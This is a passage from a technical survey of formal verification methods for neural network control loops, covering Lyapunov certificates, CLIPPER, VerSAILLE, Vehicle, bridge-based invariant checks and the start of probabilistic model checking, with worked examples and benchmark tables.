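V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x),

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V has fallen to at most 0.5 per cent of its starting value after fifty steps, and it keeps falling. The query contains one copy of the controller, however long the machine runs.

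The condition proves this only for a set of states that the loop cannot leave. The natural choice is the set where V(x) < ρ for some limit ρ, but its boundary is usually curved, and α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, solved this by choosing a box and checking that every state x in it meets at least one of two requirements:

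- V(x) is at least ρ, so the proof makes no claim about x.
- The next state lies in the box, and V falls by the required fraction.

The states in the box with V(x) < ρ then form an inductive invariant from which every trajectory converges to the target. The verifier can repeat the query with different values of ρ to find the largest one it can verify.

Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box and then kept only the largest set V(x) < ρ that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues show how much this leaves out with a two-variable system in which the controller shrinks the state by a tenth at each step and V is the squared distance from zero. On the square from −1 to 1 in each direction, the earlier approach certifies the circle of radius 1, about 79 per cent of the area, while the new condition certifies the whole square.

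The check is difficult at the target state, because both sides of the condition are zero there and any looseness in the bounds makes it fail. For the example loop with κ = 0.1, V(x) = |x| can be written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On [0, 1] every ReLU is linear, so the linear bounds are exact, and the check passes because V falls from x to 0.5x, well below the required 0.9x. On any interval with zero in its interior, however narrow, the upper linear bound on V at the next state is above zero at x = 0, where V is zero, so the check fails.

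If the box is [−1, 2], repeated halving never cuts exactly at zero. The tutorial's code allows a tolerance of one millionth, which would end the search after about twenty halvings. Yang and colleagues changed the cutting rule to favour cuts at the target state, and a single cut there settles this example.

### Results for learned controllers

Yang and colleagues trained controllers and Lyapunov functions together, then verified them. One system was a pendulum whose motor can supply at most a third of the largest torque that gravity exerts, so it can hold the pendulum still only within about 19 degrees of upright. The controller received only the angle, so a second network, the observer, estimated the full state. The proof has to cover both the true state and the estimation error, which raises the number of variables from two to four. To their knowledge, this was the first formal neural certificate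 for the pendulum with such limited measurements. They also verified a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with an observer.

Their training procedure searched for violations and added them to the training data. Shi, Li and colleagues, in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, instead used the verifier's bounds as a training target, which is possible because the bounds are differentiable. On their largest system, a planar quadrotor with an observer, verification was more than 11 times faster than for the previous best controller, and the certified region was 164 times larger. Li and colleagues report a smaller, fivefold speedup in verification on a planar quadrotor.

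If the factor of 164 refers to volume, it is less impressive than it looks, because in six dimensions a region only 2.3 times as wide in each direction has about 150 times the volume. The gain in speed is easier to interpret and is consistent with the competition's navigation results.

The number of state variables limits this approach more than the size of the network does, because the number of pieces can grow as steeply as it does for tools that divide the starting set. If a proof has to divide the range of each of twelve variables into ten parts, a processor that handles 10,000 pieces at once needs 100 million rounds. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes another branch-and-bound verifier for graphics processors and reports faster proofs on six systems, but it also reports that the computation required grows rapidly with the number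 of variables and can become prohibitive.

### Continuous time and its assumptions

For a differential equation, V must fall along the direction of motion, so the condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x), where ∇V is the gradient of V. α,β-CROWN extends the graph with nodes that calculate the gradient by the chain rule, and it bounds them like the other nodes. Li and colleagues do not check this condition in a small region around the target, where V is below some c₁. They also require the motion to point inwards wherever the region V ≤ c₂ meets the walls of the box. The proof then shows that every trajectory from the larger region enters the smaller one in finite time and stays there.

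The same construction works for barrier functions, which are positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge. The barrier condition limits how fast the function can fall along a trajectory, so no trajectory that starts inside the set can leave it.

Both conditions use the action π(x) for the current state, so they describe a controller that reacts at every instant. If the real controller is digital, these certificates have the same limitation as immrax's proofs.

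Continuous-time proofs can also be hard for the verification algorithm. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperlyve* that the verifier has to bound V and the dynamics together, and that these bounds quickly become loose over a large box. Their tool first finds the regions in which a ReLU Lyapunov function is linear. The function's gradient is constant within each region, so the tool only has to bound the dynamics. In a two-variable example, an eight-neuron candidate for V divides the box into 16 regions. The tool finds violations in ten of them and returns the violations as training data.

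Yarbrough and colleagues report order-of-magnitude speed-ups over branch-and-bound verifiers and proofs for systems that those verifiers could not handle. Their larger figure, a speed-up of more than 150 times, is for finding regions, compared with other tools for that task. Hyperlyve requires the closed-loop dynamics to be continuously differentiable. A ReLU controller usually introduces corners where the dynamics are not differentiable, so α,β-CROWN still covers a case that Hyperlyve does not.

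### When the environment model is also a network

Engineers who have no equations for a machine can train a network to predict its next state. Such a model suits a network verifier particularly well because it consists of operations the verifier was built to handle. Li and colleagues' first example is a step of the form x + 0.1·N(x), where N is a network with two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs. The code for this example is nearly the same as for an ordinary network query.

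*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* applies the idea to quadrotors and robots that push objects, in systems with up to 72 dimensions. Its tool, DiffReach, accepts neural networks as the controller, the dynamics or both. For continuous-time systems, it combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models. It keeps every linear term but only a restricted set of quadratic terms, so that the computation suits graphics processors. With 72 variables, the model has about 10,000 coefficients, compared with hundreds of thousands in a full quadratic model. DiffReach is fast enough for a robot to compute reachable sets while it plans its next actions.

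All these proofs are about the learned model, just as NSVerify's were about its trained approximation of the pendulum. DiffReach's planning problem represents modelling and sensor errors as uncertainty about the current state. This covers an error in the starting state, but a learned model can make a new error at every later step.

Li and colleagues give a condition for disturbances that could close this gap. Suppose the true next state of the example loop differs from the model's by up to 0.1. The radius changes from r to 0.5r + 0.1 at each step. A trajectory that starts in [−1, 1] stays there and approaches [−0.2, 0.2], but it may never settle at zero. Errors of up to 0.5 per step would still keep it in [−1, 1]. The verifier can check such a condition for any given error bound, but the bound itself has to come from another source.

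### How CLIPPER adds the environment to the graph

A Lyapunov proof needs a suitable function V, and many of the competition's requirements have a deadline instead of a target state. For these requirements, Akinwande and colleagues unroll the loop. The main parts of their method, published in September 2026, are RAIL, an interface that turns the dynamics into nodes of the verifier's graph, and CLIPPER, the branch-and-bound search that runs on the resulting graph.

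RAIL starts from the polyhedral enclosures of OvertPoly, which give a lower and an upper value for a function at each point of a grid. A network verifier cannot use these enclosures directly because it needs one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound over a whole box. For the lower bound, RAIL chooses a slope and moves a line with that slope down until it lies on or below every lower value. It finds the upper bound in the same way, moving a line up until it lies on or above every upper value.

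The earlier enclosure of v² has grid points at speeds of 20, 30 and 40. With a slope of 60, the lower line is 60v − 925 and the upper line is 60v − 800, so the gap is 125. Splitting the range at 30 allows a separate slope for each half, which reduces the gap to 25. Any slope gives a sound bound, so the program can optimise the slopes in the same way as α.

Each time step in the graph contains a copy of the controller, the nodes for the dynamics and a final node that sums the terms to give the next state. CLIPPER can bound this graph quickly by reducing the reachable set to a box after every step. It can also compute tighter bounds, more slowly, by expressing each later state in terms of the starting state and the disturbances, which preserves the dependence between variables. It uses the slower method only at steps where the boxes fail to prove the property.

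CLIPPER can split the starting set, as other tools do. It can also split a neuron or the set of states at a later step, in which case each piece of the set needs its own bounds for the rest of the run. CLIPPER estimates how much each option would improve the final bound and chooses the best.

### CLIPPER on the competition's benchmarks

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on twelve problems from the 2025 ARCH competition, using Euler's method to discretise the differential equations. They ran five other tools on the same discrete-time systems, using a 16-core workstation with one graphics card. The table gives times in seconds for CLIPPER and four of the others. An asterisk marks a requirement that is false for the discretised system; in those cases, the time is for computing the reachable sets. A cross means an error or an inconclusive result, and a dash means the tool does not support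 the problem.

| Control loop | State variables | Hidden layers | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 0.5 | 60 | 10 | ✗ | 12 |
| Cart with rotating arm, ReLU | 4 | 3 × 100 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | ✗ | 562 |
| Cart with rotating arm, sigmoid* | 4 | 3 × 20 | 0.3 | 17 | 13 | 0.8 | – |
| Cart with rotating arm, tanh* | 4 | 3 × 20 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | – |
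| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 79 | 13 | ✗ | ✗ | 3,941 |
| Single pendulum* | 2 | 2 × 25 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Aeroplane* | 12 | 100, 100, 20 | 15 | ✗ | 61 | ✗ | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3.5 | ✗ | 20 | 2.4 | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 865 | 265 | ✗ | ✗ | – |
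| Navigation, trained with sets | 4 | 2 × 64 | 106 | 7.4 | ✗ | ✗ | – |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight true requirements and computed reachable sets for all four false ones. OVERTVerify, the fifth tool compared with CLIPPER, solved the same four problems as OvertPoly and took four and a half hours on the unicycle. CLIPPER was between about 3.5 and 1,400 times faster than these two MILP tools. They could not be applied to the other eight problems, seven of which have controllers with sigmoid or tanh units, which CLIPPER supports.

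The comparison with the other tools is less conclusive. CORA failed here on the quadrotor and attitude control, although it proved both requirements in the 2026 competition. CROWN-Reach settled the most problems in that competition but solved only four of twelve here. Akinwande and colleagues had to modify CROWN-Reach's source code because it has no discrete-time mode, and they ran CORA on cruise control with a less precise setting because the competition's setting made it crash. They checked the other settings against each team's own scripts, but the failures may still reflect the adaptation as much as the methods.

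Euler's method also made some true requirements false. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach used the original differential equations and proved three of the four requirements that are false under Euler's method, those for the single pendulum and for the cart with sigmoid and tanh controllers. The approximation's effect on the cart may explain why. Apart from the arm's small push, the cart swings back and forth with constant amplitude. An Euler step of half a second multiplies that amplitude by about 1.12, so ten steps roughly triple it, and the controller has to handle the extra swing.

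One of the six proofs, for the cart with the ReLU controller, is doubtful as described. The paper gives a time step of one second and requires every variable to stay between −2 and 2. With that step, the cart moves from every permitted start to a position between about −2.4 and −3.0 in three steps, whatever the controller does. This would violate the requirement, so the experiment probably used a smaller step than the paper states.

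### Where the precision came from

CLIPPER never split a neuron in these experiments. The controllers are small and most of the error in the bounds came from the dynamics, so splitting the states always looked better than splitting neurons. In the first pass on the unicycle, only seven of the 500 neurons could be either active or inactive. The results therefore support CLIPPER's handling of the environment, but they do not test the joint search over states and neurons that distinguishes it from earlier tools.

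Dividing states at later steps helped modestly. With 96 pieces, the volume of the final set was smaller by a factor of 1.4 for the unicycle and 1.7 for attitude control than when CLIPPER divided only the starting set. The computation took 25 and 15 per cent longer, respectively. The width of the set in each variable shrank by less than a tenth.

Another test compared RAIL's nodes with the verifier's built-in treatment of sines, cosines and products. On the unicycle, the built-in operations produced a set about a third the volume of RAIL's, but took 88 seconds to RAIL's 12. Li and colleagues' simpler approach of coding the dynamics directly is therefore a serious alternative to RAIL for this system.

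Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's faster times on the unicycle and navigation problems to CLIPPER's use of boxes, which fit poorly when the set of states rotates. The navigation results also provide independent evidence that training with sets makes a controller faster to verify. CLIPPER took eight times as long on the ordinary controller as on the one trained with sets, and its developers did not devise that training method.

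### Emergency braking from camera images

To test a larger controller, Akinwande and colleagues used a camera-based emergency braking system for a car approaching a stopped obstacle. The state consists of the car's distance to the obstacle and its speed. A generator network produces the camera image from the distance and four small random inputs, and a convolutional network turns the image and speed into a braking command every 0.05 seconds. The generator and controller together form one large network, and the car's motion is linear.

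Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and used α,β-CROWN on up to three unrolled steps. This left 3,868 cells that they could not show to be either safe or unsafe. CLIPPER later settled 1,116 of these in 120 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

Of the 1,116 cells proved safe, 1,105 appear to follow from the car's motion alone. The braking command cannot be negative, and drag slows the car a little at every step, so if the car would stop in time without braking, the cell is safe whatever the network outputs. If so, at most eleven of the cells proved safe needed the network analysis. The other 2,752 cells remained unresolved, and Akinwande and colleagues expect them to require neuron splits.

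### What the user still has to supply

These tools show that a network verifier's engine can analyse an environment. The interface has no separate input for the environment, so the user has to write the dynamics into the computation graph, and the verifier cannot check whether they describe the right system. Lyapunov queries also need a candidate Lyapunov function V, which usually comes from training.

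Physical systems under digital control need more work. A user could keep Euler's method and add its error to each step as a disturbance. For the cart, a half-second step can put the position off by about 0.125, while the starting range is 0.02 wide. Steps of 0.01 seconds would reduce the error to about 0.00005 per step, or roughly 0.025 over five seconds, which is small compared with a goal region 0.3 wide. The graph would then contain 500 copies of the dynamics but still ten of the controller. CROWN-Reach and DiffReach avoid most of those copies by using Taylor models, which allow longer steps.

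## How VerSAILLE and Vehicle leave the environment to a theorem prover

α,β-CROWN and CLIPPER verify a loop by writing the environment model into the network verifier's graph. The opposite strategy keeps the environment out of the verifier. An engineer first proves, without looking at any network, that every controller obeying a certain rule is safe in the environment. A network verifier then checks that one particular network obeys the rule. The first proof suits a theorem prover, a program in which a person builds a mathematical proof and the computer checks every step. The second is an open-loop query.

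### One query for all time

In the example loop, the next state is x + u, where u is the action. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and the action satisfies

−1 − x ≤ u ≤ 1 − x.

Adding x to all three parts shows that the next state also lies in [−1, 1]. The interval [−1, 1] is therefore an inductive invariant for every controller that obeys the rule, including one that does nothing (u = 0) and one that sets the state to zero in one step (u = −x).

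The engineer still has to check that the controller π obeys the rule, i.e. that −1 ≤ x + π(x) ≤ 1 for every x in [−1, 1]. This holds because x + π(x) = 0.5x. This single open-loop query, with one copy of the controller, proves that the state never leaves [−1, 1], however long the loop runs. If the engineer retrains the controller, they only have to rerun the query.

The rule has to depend on the state, because u = 0 is the only action that is safe at both x = 1 and x = −1.

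### The environment as a program

VerSAILLE (Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes) applies this strategy to machines that move in continuous time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer present it in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, which also contains the cruise-control invariant described earlier. They start from a control envelope, a rule that gives the permitted actions in each state and usually leaves the controller a choice.

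The proof about the envelope uses differential dynamic logic, or dL, a language for statements about programs that can contain differential equations. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain it with a deliberately simple car. Its position p must stay positive, the controller sets its velocity v directly, and the controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds. The safety claim is

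T > 0 and p > 0 → [(control; plant)*] p > 0.

Here "control" means choosing any v for which p + T·v > 0, and "plant" means letting p change at the rate v for at most T seconds. The star repeats the two any number of times. The square brackets mean that what follows them holds after every possible run of the program inside.

The proof is by induction, with p > 0 as the invariant. If p is positive and the controller picks a permitted velocity, p is still positive after T seconds. The car moves at constant velocity during that time, so p is positive throughout. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, checks such proofs. It can also handle differential equations that have no closed-form solution, by reasoning about the direction of motion.

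Because the plant may run for any length of time up to T, the result covers the moments between decisions. It also covers a controller that acts at irregular intervals, whereas most of the closed-loop tools assume a fixed control period.

### From the envelope to a query about the network

The envelope is a program, but a network verifier needs a formula about inputs and outputs. A technique called ModelPlex derives this formula from the envelope. It writes v⁺ for the newly chosen velocity, and for the simple car it gives p + T·v⁺ > 0, along with conditions that the controller must reset the clock and leave the position unchanged. VerSAILLE then puts the invariant in front:

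p > 0 → p + T·v⁺ > 0.

The verifier has to prove this for every p, with v⁺ equal to the network's output. The invariant restricts the query to states where the safety proof applies. Without it, the network would also have to choose a permitted action in states where no action could prevent a crash.

Teuber and colleagues prove that if the query holds, the whole loop is safe for unlimited time. The proof represents the network as a dL program that behaves exactly like it, but nobody has to enter the network's weights into the theorem prover. When the query holds, the envelope permits every action of this program, so every run of the loop with the network is also a run of the loop that KeYmaera X has already verified.

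In the cruise-control model, the car ahead drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap, v the rate at which it changes (negative when it is closing) and a the rate at which v changes. (The paper's formulas are not consistent about the sign of a; here a positive value slows the closing.) The envelope always permits full braking, a = B. It permits another value of a if

2B·(p + T·v + ½T²·a) > (v + T·a)².

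The brackets contain the gap and relative speed after T seconds, so the condition requires that the car could still stop in time if it waited that long before braking fully. Another condition covers cases where the gap closes and reopens between two decisions.

With the paper's values of B = 100 and T = 0.1, a gap of 5 closing at 25 is inside the invariant, because the braking distance is 25²/200 = 3.125. If the controller does nothing for a tenth of a second, the gap shrinks to 2.5, which is too short for the car to stop. The envelope therefore requires an a of at least about 22.

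### Why ordinary verifiers cannot answer the query

The rule for the example loop is linear, so any verifier that can add the state to the action can check it. The cruise-control query multiplies variables, and it combines its conditions with "and" and "or" in ways that the usual query format does not accept. A tool could expand the formula into a list of simple queries, but for one of the collision-avoidance networks, that list could contain up to 39 trillion combinations.

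Teuber and colleagues' procedure, Mosaic, turns the query into linear ones in three stages.

1. It uses OVERT to enclose each nonlinear condition between piecewise-linear ones.
2. It divides the network's input space into regions in which the same linear input conditions hold, and collects all the unsafe outputs for each region into one query. The verifier then analyses each region only once. The 39 trillion combinations become about 19,000 queries.
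3. It checks every violation that the verifier finds, because some exist only in the linear approximation.

The third stage relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. Each violation lies in a region where the network is a single linear function, so Mosaic replaces the network with that function and passes the original polynomial conditions to Z3, a general-purpose logic solver. This leaves only as many unknowns as the network has inputs. If Z3 finds no solution, Mosaic discards the region.

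Mosaic is therefore sound and complete for ReLU networks. Given enough time, it determines whether the network obeys the envelope. Teuber and colleagues implemented it in the tool N³V (NCubeV), which uses nnenum as its network verifier. N³V can list every region of states in which a network violates the envelope.

VNN-LIB 2.0, which permits multiplication, has since narrowed the gap between this query and ordinary verifiers.

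### Cruise control without a time limit

Teuber and colleagues trained a cruise controller with four layers of 64 ReLUs and checked it for gaps up to 100 and relative speeds between −200 and 200. N³V found unsafe actions for about 3 per cent of the inputs, and simulations from some of these states ended in crashes. The researchers then retrained the network, starting about 13 per cent of the practice runs in the unsafe regions. After two rounds, the only unsafe region left had gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake can take over. N³V proved in 124 seconds that the network stays within the envelope everywhere else.

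They also gave the problem to four closed-loop tools, with a starting set that covered 0.009 per cent of the states:

| Tool | Settings tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NNV | 4 | Safe for 0.1 seconds, after 711 seconds of computation |
| JuliaReach | 4 | Unknown |
| CORA | 10 | Unknown |
| POLAR | 12 | Unknown |

The comparison shows a real difference, but the conditions were not equal. The 124 seconds do not include the KeYmaera X proof, which took human work, although an engineer can reuse it for every later network. The developers of the other tools did not choose the settings. CORA and JuliaReach can verify the ARCH competition's cruise-control benchmark in a few seconds, but from a much narrower set of starting states and for only 5 seconds of driving.

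A second experiment suggests why tools that over-approximate have trouble with this task. The researchers tried to use NNV to prove that no trajectory leaves the invariant. Because the invariant has a curved edge, they had to start from a simpler set inside it and leave out states near the edge. With one choice of margins, NNV "verified" even the original network, which causes crashes. The result was correct for the states that were included, but those most likely to lead to a crash had been left out.

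General-purpose logic solvers did no better. Teuber and colleagues gave six of them the complete query, including the network, for both the original and the retrained controller, and none produced an answer within the 12-hour limit.

### Collision avoidance

The largest test used VerticalCAS networks with six layers of 45 ReLUs. Jeannin and other researchers had already proved an envelope for this kind of system safe in dL while working on the airborne collision-avoidance system ACAS X. The envelope requires the pilot to follow the advice with at least a minimum acceleration, whereas VenMAS allowed the pilot only three acceleration values.

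N³V covered every encounter in which the intruder flies level, at most 8,000 feet above or below the ownship, and the aircraft are between 6 and 40 seconds from losing horizontal separation. The ownship could climb or descend at up to 100 feet per second. Like the earlier dL proof, the analysis ignored the advisory "clear of conflict".

| Previous advisory | Result | Time (hours) | Unsafe regions |
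|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

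In one of the unsafe cases, the pilot is following the system's advice to climb when the next network outputs an instruction to descend. Six seconds later, the aircraft are close enough to count as a near mid-air collision. The proof for "do not climb" needed Mosaic's third stage because the linear approximation alone produced false violations.

The two safe networks do not make the whole system safe, because either may hand over to one of the six unsafe ones. The safe results also depend on the intruder flying level. A partial search with a climbing or descending intruder also found violations for "do not climb" and "do not descend".

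In a third case study, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in random wind. The network completed 30,000 test steps without a crash, but N³V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Testing missed them because they lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produces.

### A simulator with different brakes

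Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a car (the ego car) following another car of varying speed on a single-lane highway. Their envelope assumes that the car in front may brake as hard as any car can, while the ego car is guaranteed only a lower minimum deceleration. Suppose both drive at 30 m/s, the car in front can brake at 8 m/s² and the ego car is guaranteed only 5 m/s². The car in front can stop in about 56 metres, while the ego car may need 90. The ego car therefore needs a gap of at least 34 metres, plus one car length and an allowance for its reaction time.

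The proof did not apply to the networks supplied with the case study, because the simulator differed from its written specification. In the specification, "brake" slows the car, but in the simulator's default setting it lowers a target speed by 5. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 therefore speeds up to 15 when the network brakes. Verifying the original networks against the written model would not have shown how they control the simulated car.

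Prebet and colleagues changed the setting and trained two new networks. NCubeV found violations in both. It took 3.6 hours on the first network and found 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment.

### Vehicle and the embedding gap

VerSAILLE derives the network's rule from the envelope, but a real network rarely works with metres and seconds. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, study the conversion between physical quantities and the numbers that a network reads. They divide the proof of a whole system into three statements:

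1. Every controller that obeys the rule keeps the system safe.
2. Every network with a certain property obeys the rule, once the program around it has converted the physical quantities into network inputs and the outputs back into actions.
3. The actual network has that property.

A theorem prover suits the first statement and a network verifier suits the third, but neither suits the second. Network verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary conversions, and in a theorem prover the user would have to write out the network's property by hand, possibly for tens of thousands of inputs with no physical meaning. Daggitt and colleagues call this the embedding gap.

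Their example is a car in a cross-wind on a road 6 metres wide. At each step the wind speed changes by at most 1, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. The controller reads the current measurement s and the previous one r, and changes the car's sideways velocity by c(s, r). The rule requires

|c(s, r) + 2s − r| < 1.25

whenever both measurements lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

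The bound of 1.25 comes from a short calculation. Let p be the car's current position and q its previous one. The car moves by its velocity plus the wind speed, so if neither changed, its next position would be p + (p − q), or 2p − q. The controller adds c to this, and the change in the wind adds at most 1 in either direction. Because of sensor errors, 2p − q can differ from 2s − r by up to 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, so it is on the road if p and q are.

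*Vehicle* (2022), the first paper on the tool, explicitly assumes that the velocity and the wind speed can both grow without limit. A tool that computed the reachable set would have to track ever wider ranges for both, but the inductive proof needs only the positions.

The network takes (s + 4)/8 as input instead of s, which maps the range from −4 to 4 onto the range from 0 to 1. The user writes the rule in metres and the conversion as a separate function, and Vehicle combines the two into queries for Marabou. The limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. If x0 and x1 are the two network inputs and y is the output, a violation requires y + 16·x0 − 8·x1 to be at least 5.25 or at most 2.75. A road engineer could check the original rule but would struggle to recognise it in the converted queries.

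Once Marabou has verified the network, Vehicle exports the rule to the theorem prover Agda, where the user has already proved the first statement. Agda receives the network as a named function without a definition, because a large network would be impractical to represent there. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has checked the new version.

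Agda accepts Vehicle's result without a proof it can check. The method also assumes exact real numbers, although the deployed network rounds. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, which Teuber and colleagues consider a serious limit for realistic machines. Daggitt and colleagues' paper on VNN-LIB queries describes a newer compiler that permits some nonlinear conditions but still needs a solver that can handle them.

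VerSAILLE and Vehicle could complement each other. KeYmaera X can model continuous motion, which the discrete Agda model lacks, and Daggitt and colleagues mention it as a tool that Vehicle might be combined with in future.

### Dividing the check automatically

VerSAILLE and Vehicle both need a human proof about the environment. For discrete-time systems, Zhou and Tripakis automate the whole check of a proposed invariant. They look for a "bridge", a statement about states and actions that satisfies two conditions:

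- For every state in the invariant, the network's action satisfies the bridge.
- Whenever a state and action satisfy the bridge, the next state is in the invariant.

A network verifier handles the first condition and Z3 the second. Neither has to deal with the network and the environment together.

The algorithm builds the bridge by splitting the state interval. In the example loop, the network verifier bounds the action on [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5]. Z3 finds that the next state could then be as large as 1.5, which is outside the invariant, so the algorithm cuts the interval in half. On [0, 1] the action lies in [−0.5, 0], so the next state lies in [−0.5, 1], which is inside the invariant. The other half is symmetrical. The bridge is "x is in [0, 1] and u in [−0.5, 0], or x is in [−1, 0] and u in [0, 0.5]". One split is enough even though the action bounds are plain intervals, because the check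 covers only one step and the excess width does not accumulate.

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on an object moving through a two-dimensional maze. They compared it with giving Z3 the entire problem, including the network, and a one-hour time limit.

| Neurons in each of two layers | Z3 alone (s) | Divided check (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 | 0.7 |
| 56 | 1,204 | 0.4 |
| 64 | No result | 0.8 |
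| 128 | No result | 2.2 |
| 512 | No result | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | No result | 1.9 |

For 128 neurons, the algorithm refuted the proposed invariant by finding a box of states from which every next state lies outside it. In a second version of the maze, noise scales each movement by an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1. The method verified all nine networks for this version in 5.2 seconds or less.

These times come from a comparison with a logic solver that was unlikely to handle large networks. Zhou and Tripakis report that NNV could follow the largest deterministic loop for 50 steps in a few seconds, so the main gain over closed-loop tools is the unlimited horizon. The maze also has only two state variables, so each cut produces only four pieces. The proof shows that the object stays in the safe region, but not that it reaches its goal.

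### Someone has to find the invariant

All three methods must be given an invariant or envelope. One came from simple physics for cruise control and from years of earlier work for collision avoidance, but a new machine may have neither source. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) searches automatically for the largest and smallest invariants of controllers with memory, but says that finding them in practice is "not straightforward".

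In one approach, a reachability tool computes a candidate envelope and a theorem prover checks it. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) starts from a robust control invariant set, a set of states from which some permitted action always keeps the system in the set, whatever the disturbance. Finite-time reachable sets help establish that a set has this property, and a derivation in dL then proves that the resulting envelope is safe for all time. The tool must still find such a set, but the final proof does not depend on trusting the tool.

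*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) covers plant models in which a neural network corrects the errors of a simpler model. Its algorithms use unions of intervals to approximate the largest controlled invariant set from inside and outside. An engineer could base an envelope on the inner approximation, although the number of intervals will probably grow quickly with the number of state variables.

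### A safe controller can fail the query

Passing the query proves that a controller is safe, but a safe controller can still fail it. Suppose the unsafe states in the example loop are those beyond ±2, and another controller sometimes overshoots to 1.2 but always comes back. It never reaches the unsafe states, but it breaks the rule for [−1, 1]. To prove this controller safe, the engineer would have to discover that the wider interval [−1.2, 1.2] is an invariant for it.

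Mosaic's completeness does not remove this problem, because it only guarantees a correct answer about the envelope. The relevance of that answer to safety depends on how many safe actions the envelope forbids. The cruise-control envelope forbids few, because when the gap is closing, even full braking cannot prevent a crash from a state outside its invariant. But a violation may still occur in a state the controller would never reach from its actual starting positions. Prebet and colleagues therefore recommend making envelopes as general as possible, and they simulate the violations to see which ones cause crashes.

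An engineer can also use the ModelPlex formula while the machine is running. A monitor checks each action and replaces any that the formula forbids with a safe fallback, such as full braking. The fallback must work in every state that satisfies the invariant, and not every machine has an obvious one. A less drastic monitor lets the network rank its possible actions and carries out the highest-ranked one that the formula permits.

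## How COOL-MC and policy predicate abstraction check policies in model-checker environments

VerSAILLE and Vehicle depend on a person proving something about the environment. Model checking replaces that proof with an automated search. A model checker reads a description of a system's states and the possible steps between them. It then explores every possible execution, as Manganaris and colleagues explain, and either confirms the property or returns an execution that violates it. Engineers write these descriptions in languages such as PRISM and JANI. Model checkers have therefore always had an environment model, and researchers had to add the neural network.

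### A Markov decision process with four states

A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment model that gives, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. These probabilities do not depend on earlier states or actions. In VenMAS, environment models allow several next states without assigning them probabilities, so the tool has to prove safety for all of them. With an MDP, a tool can also calculate how likely a failure is.

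Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, gives a small example in PRISM. A patient starts in state 0 and may pass through state 1 before reaching state 2 (survival) or state 3 (death). Three lines describe the treatments:

```
[a0] s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.3:(s'=2);
[a1] s=0 -> 0.4:(s'=1) + 0.6:(s'=3);
[a0] s=1 -> 0.8:(s'=2) + 0.2:(s'=3);
```

According to the first line, treatment a0 in state 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to state 2 with probability 0.3.

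The probability of death in this model depends on the treatment chosen in state 0. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in every state, and a controller network is one way to store it. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has random transitions but no choices. If the policy chooses a0, the patient can die only by moving to state 1 and then to state 3, which has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If it chooses a1, the probability of death is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68.

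A policy may also choose actions at random, and *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) covers this case. If the policy picks a0 with probability 0.9, the probability of death is 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.194.

Most chains contain loops, so listing all their paths is impossible. Suppose the patient in state 1 stays there with probability 0.5, survives with probability 0.4 and dies with probability 0.1. The probability p of eventually dying from state 1 then satisfies p = 0.1 + 0.5p, so p = 0.2. A probabilistic model checker such as Storm sets up one such equation for each state and solves them together. This gives the probabilities over unlimited time without unrolling the loops.

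Users state the property in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which replaces CTL's "on every path" with a probability. A typical requirement is that the probability of eventually reaching a state labelled "death" is at most 0.2.

### Running the network in every reachable state

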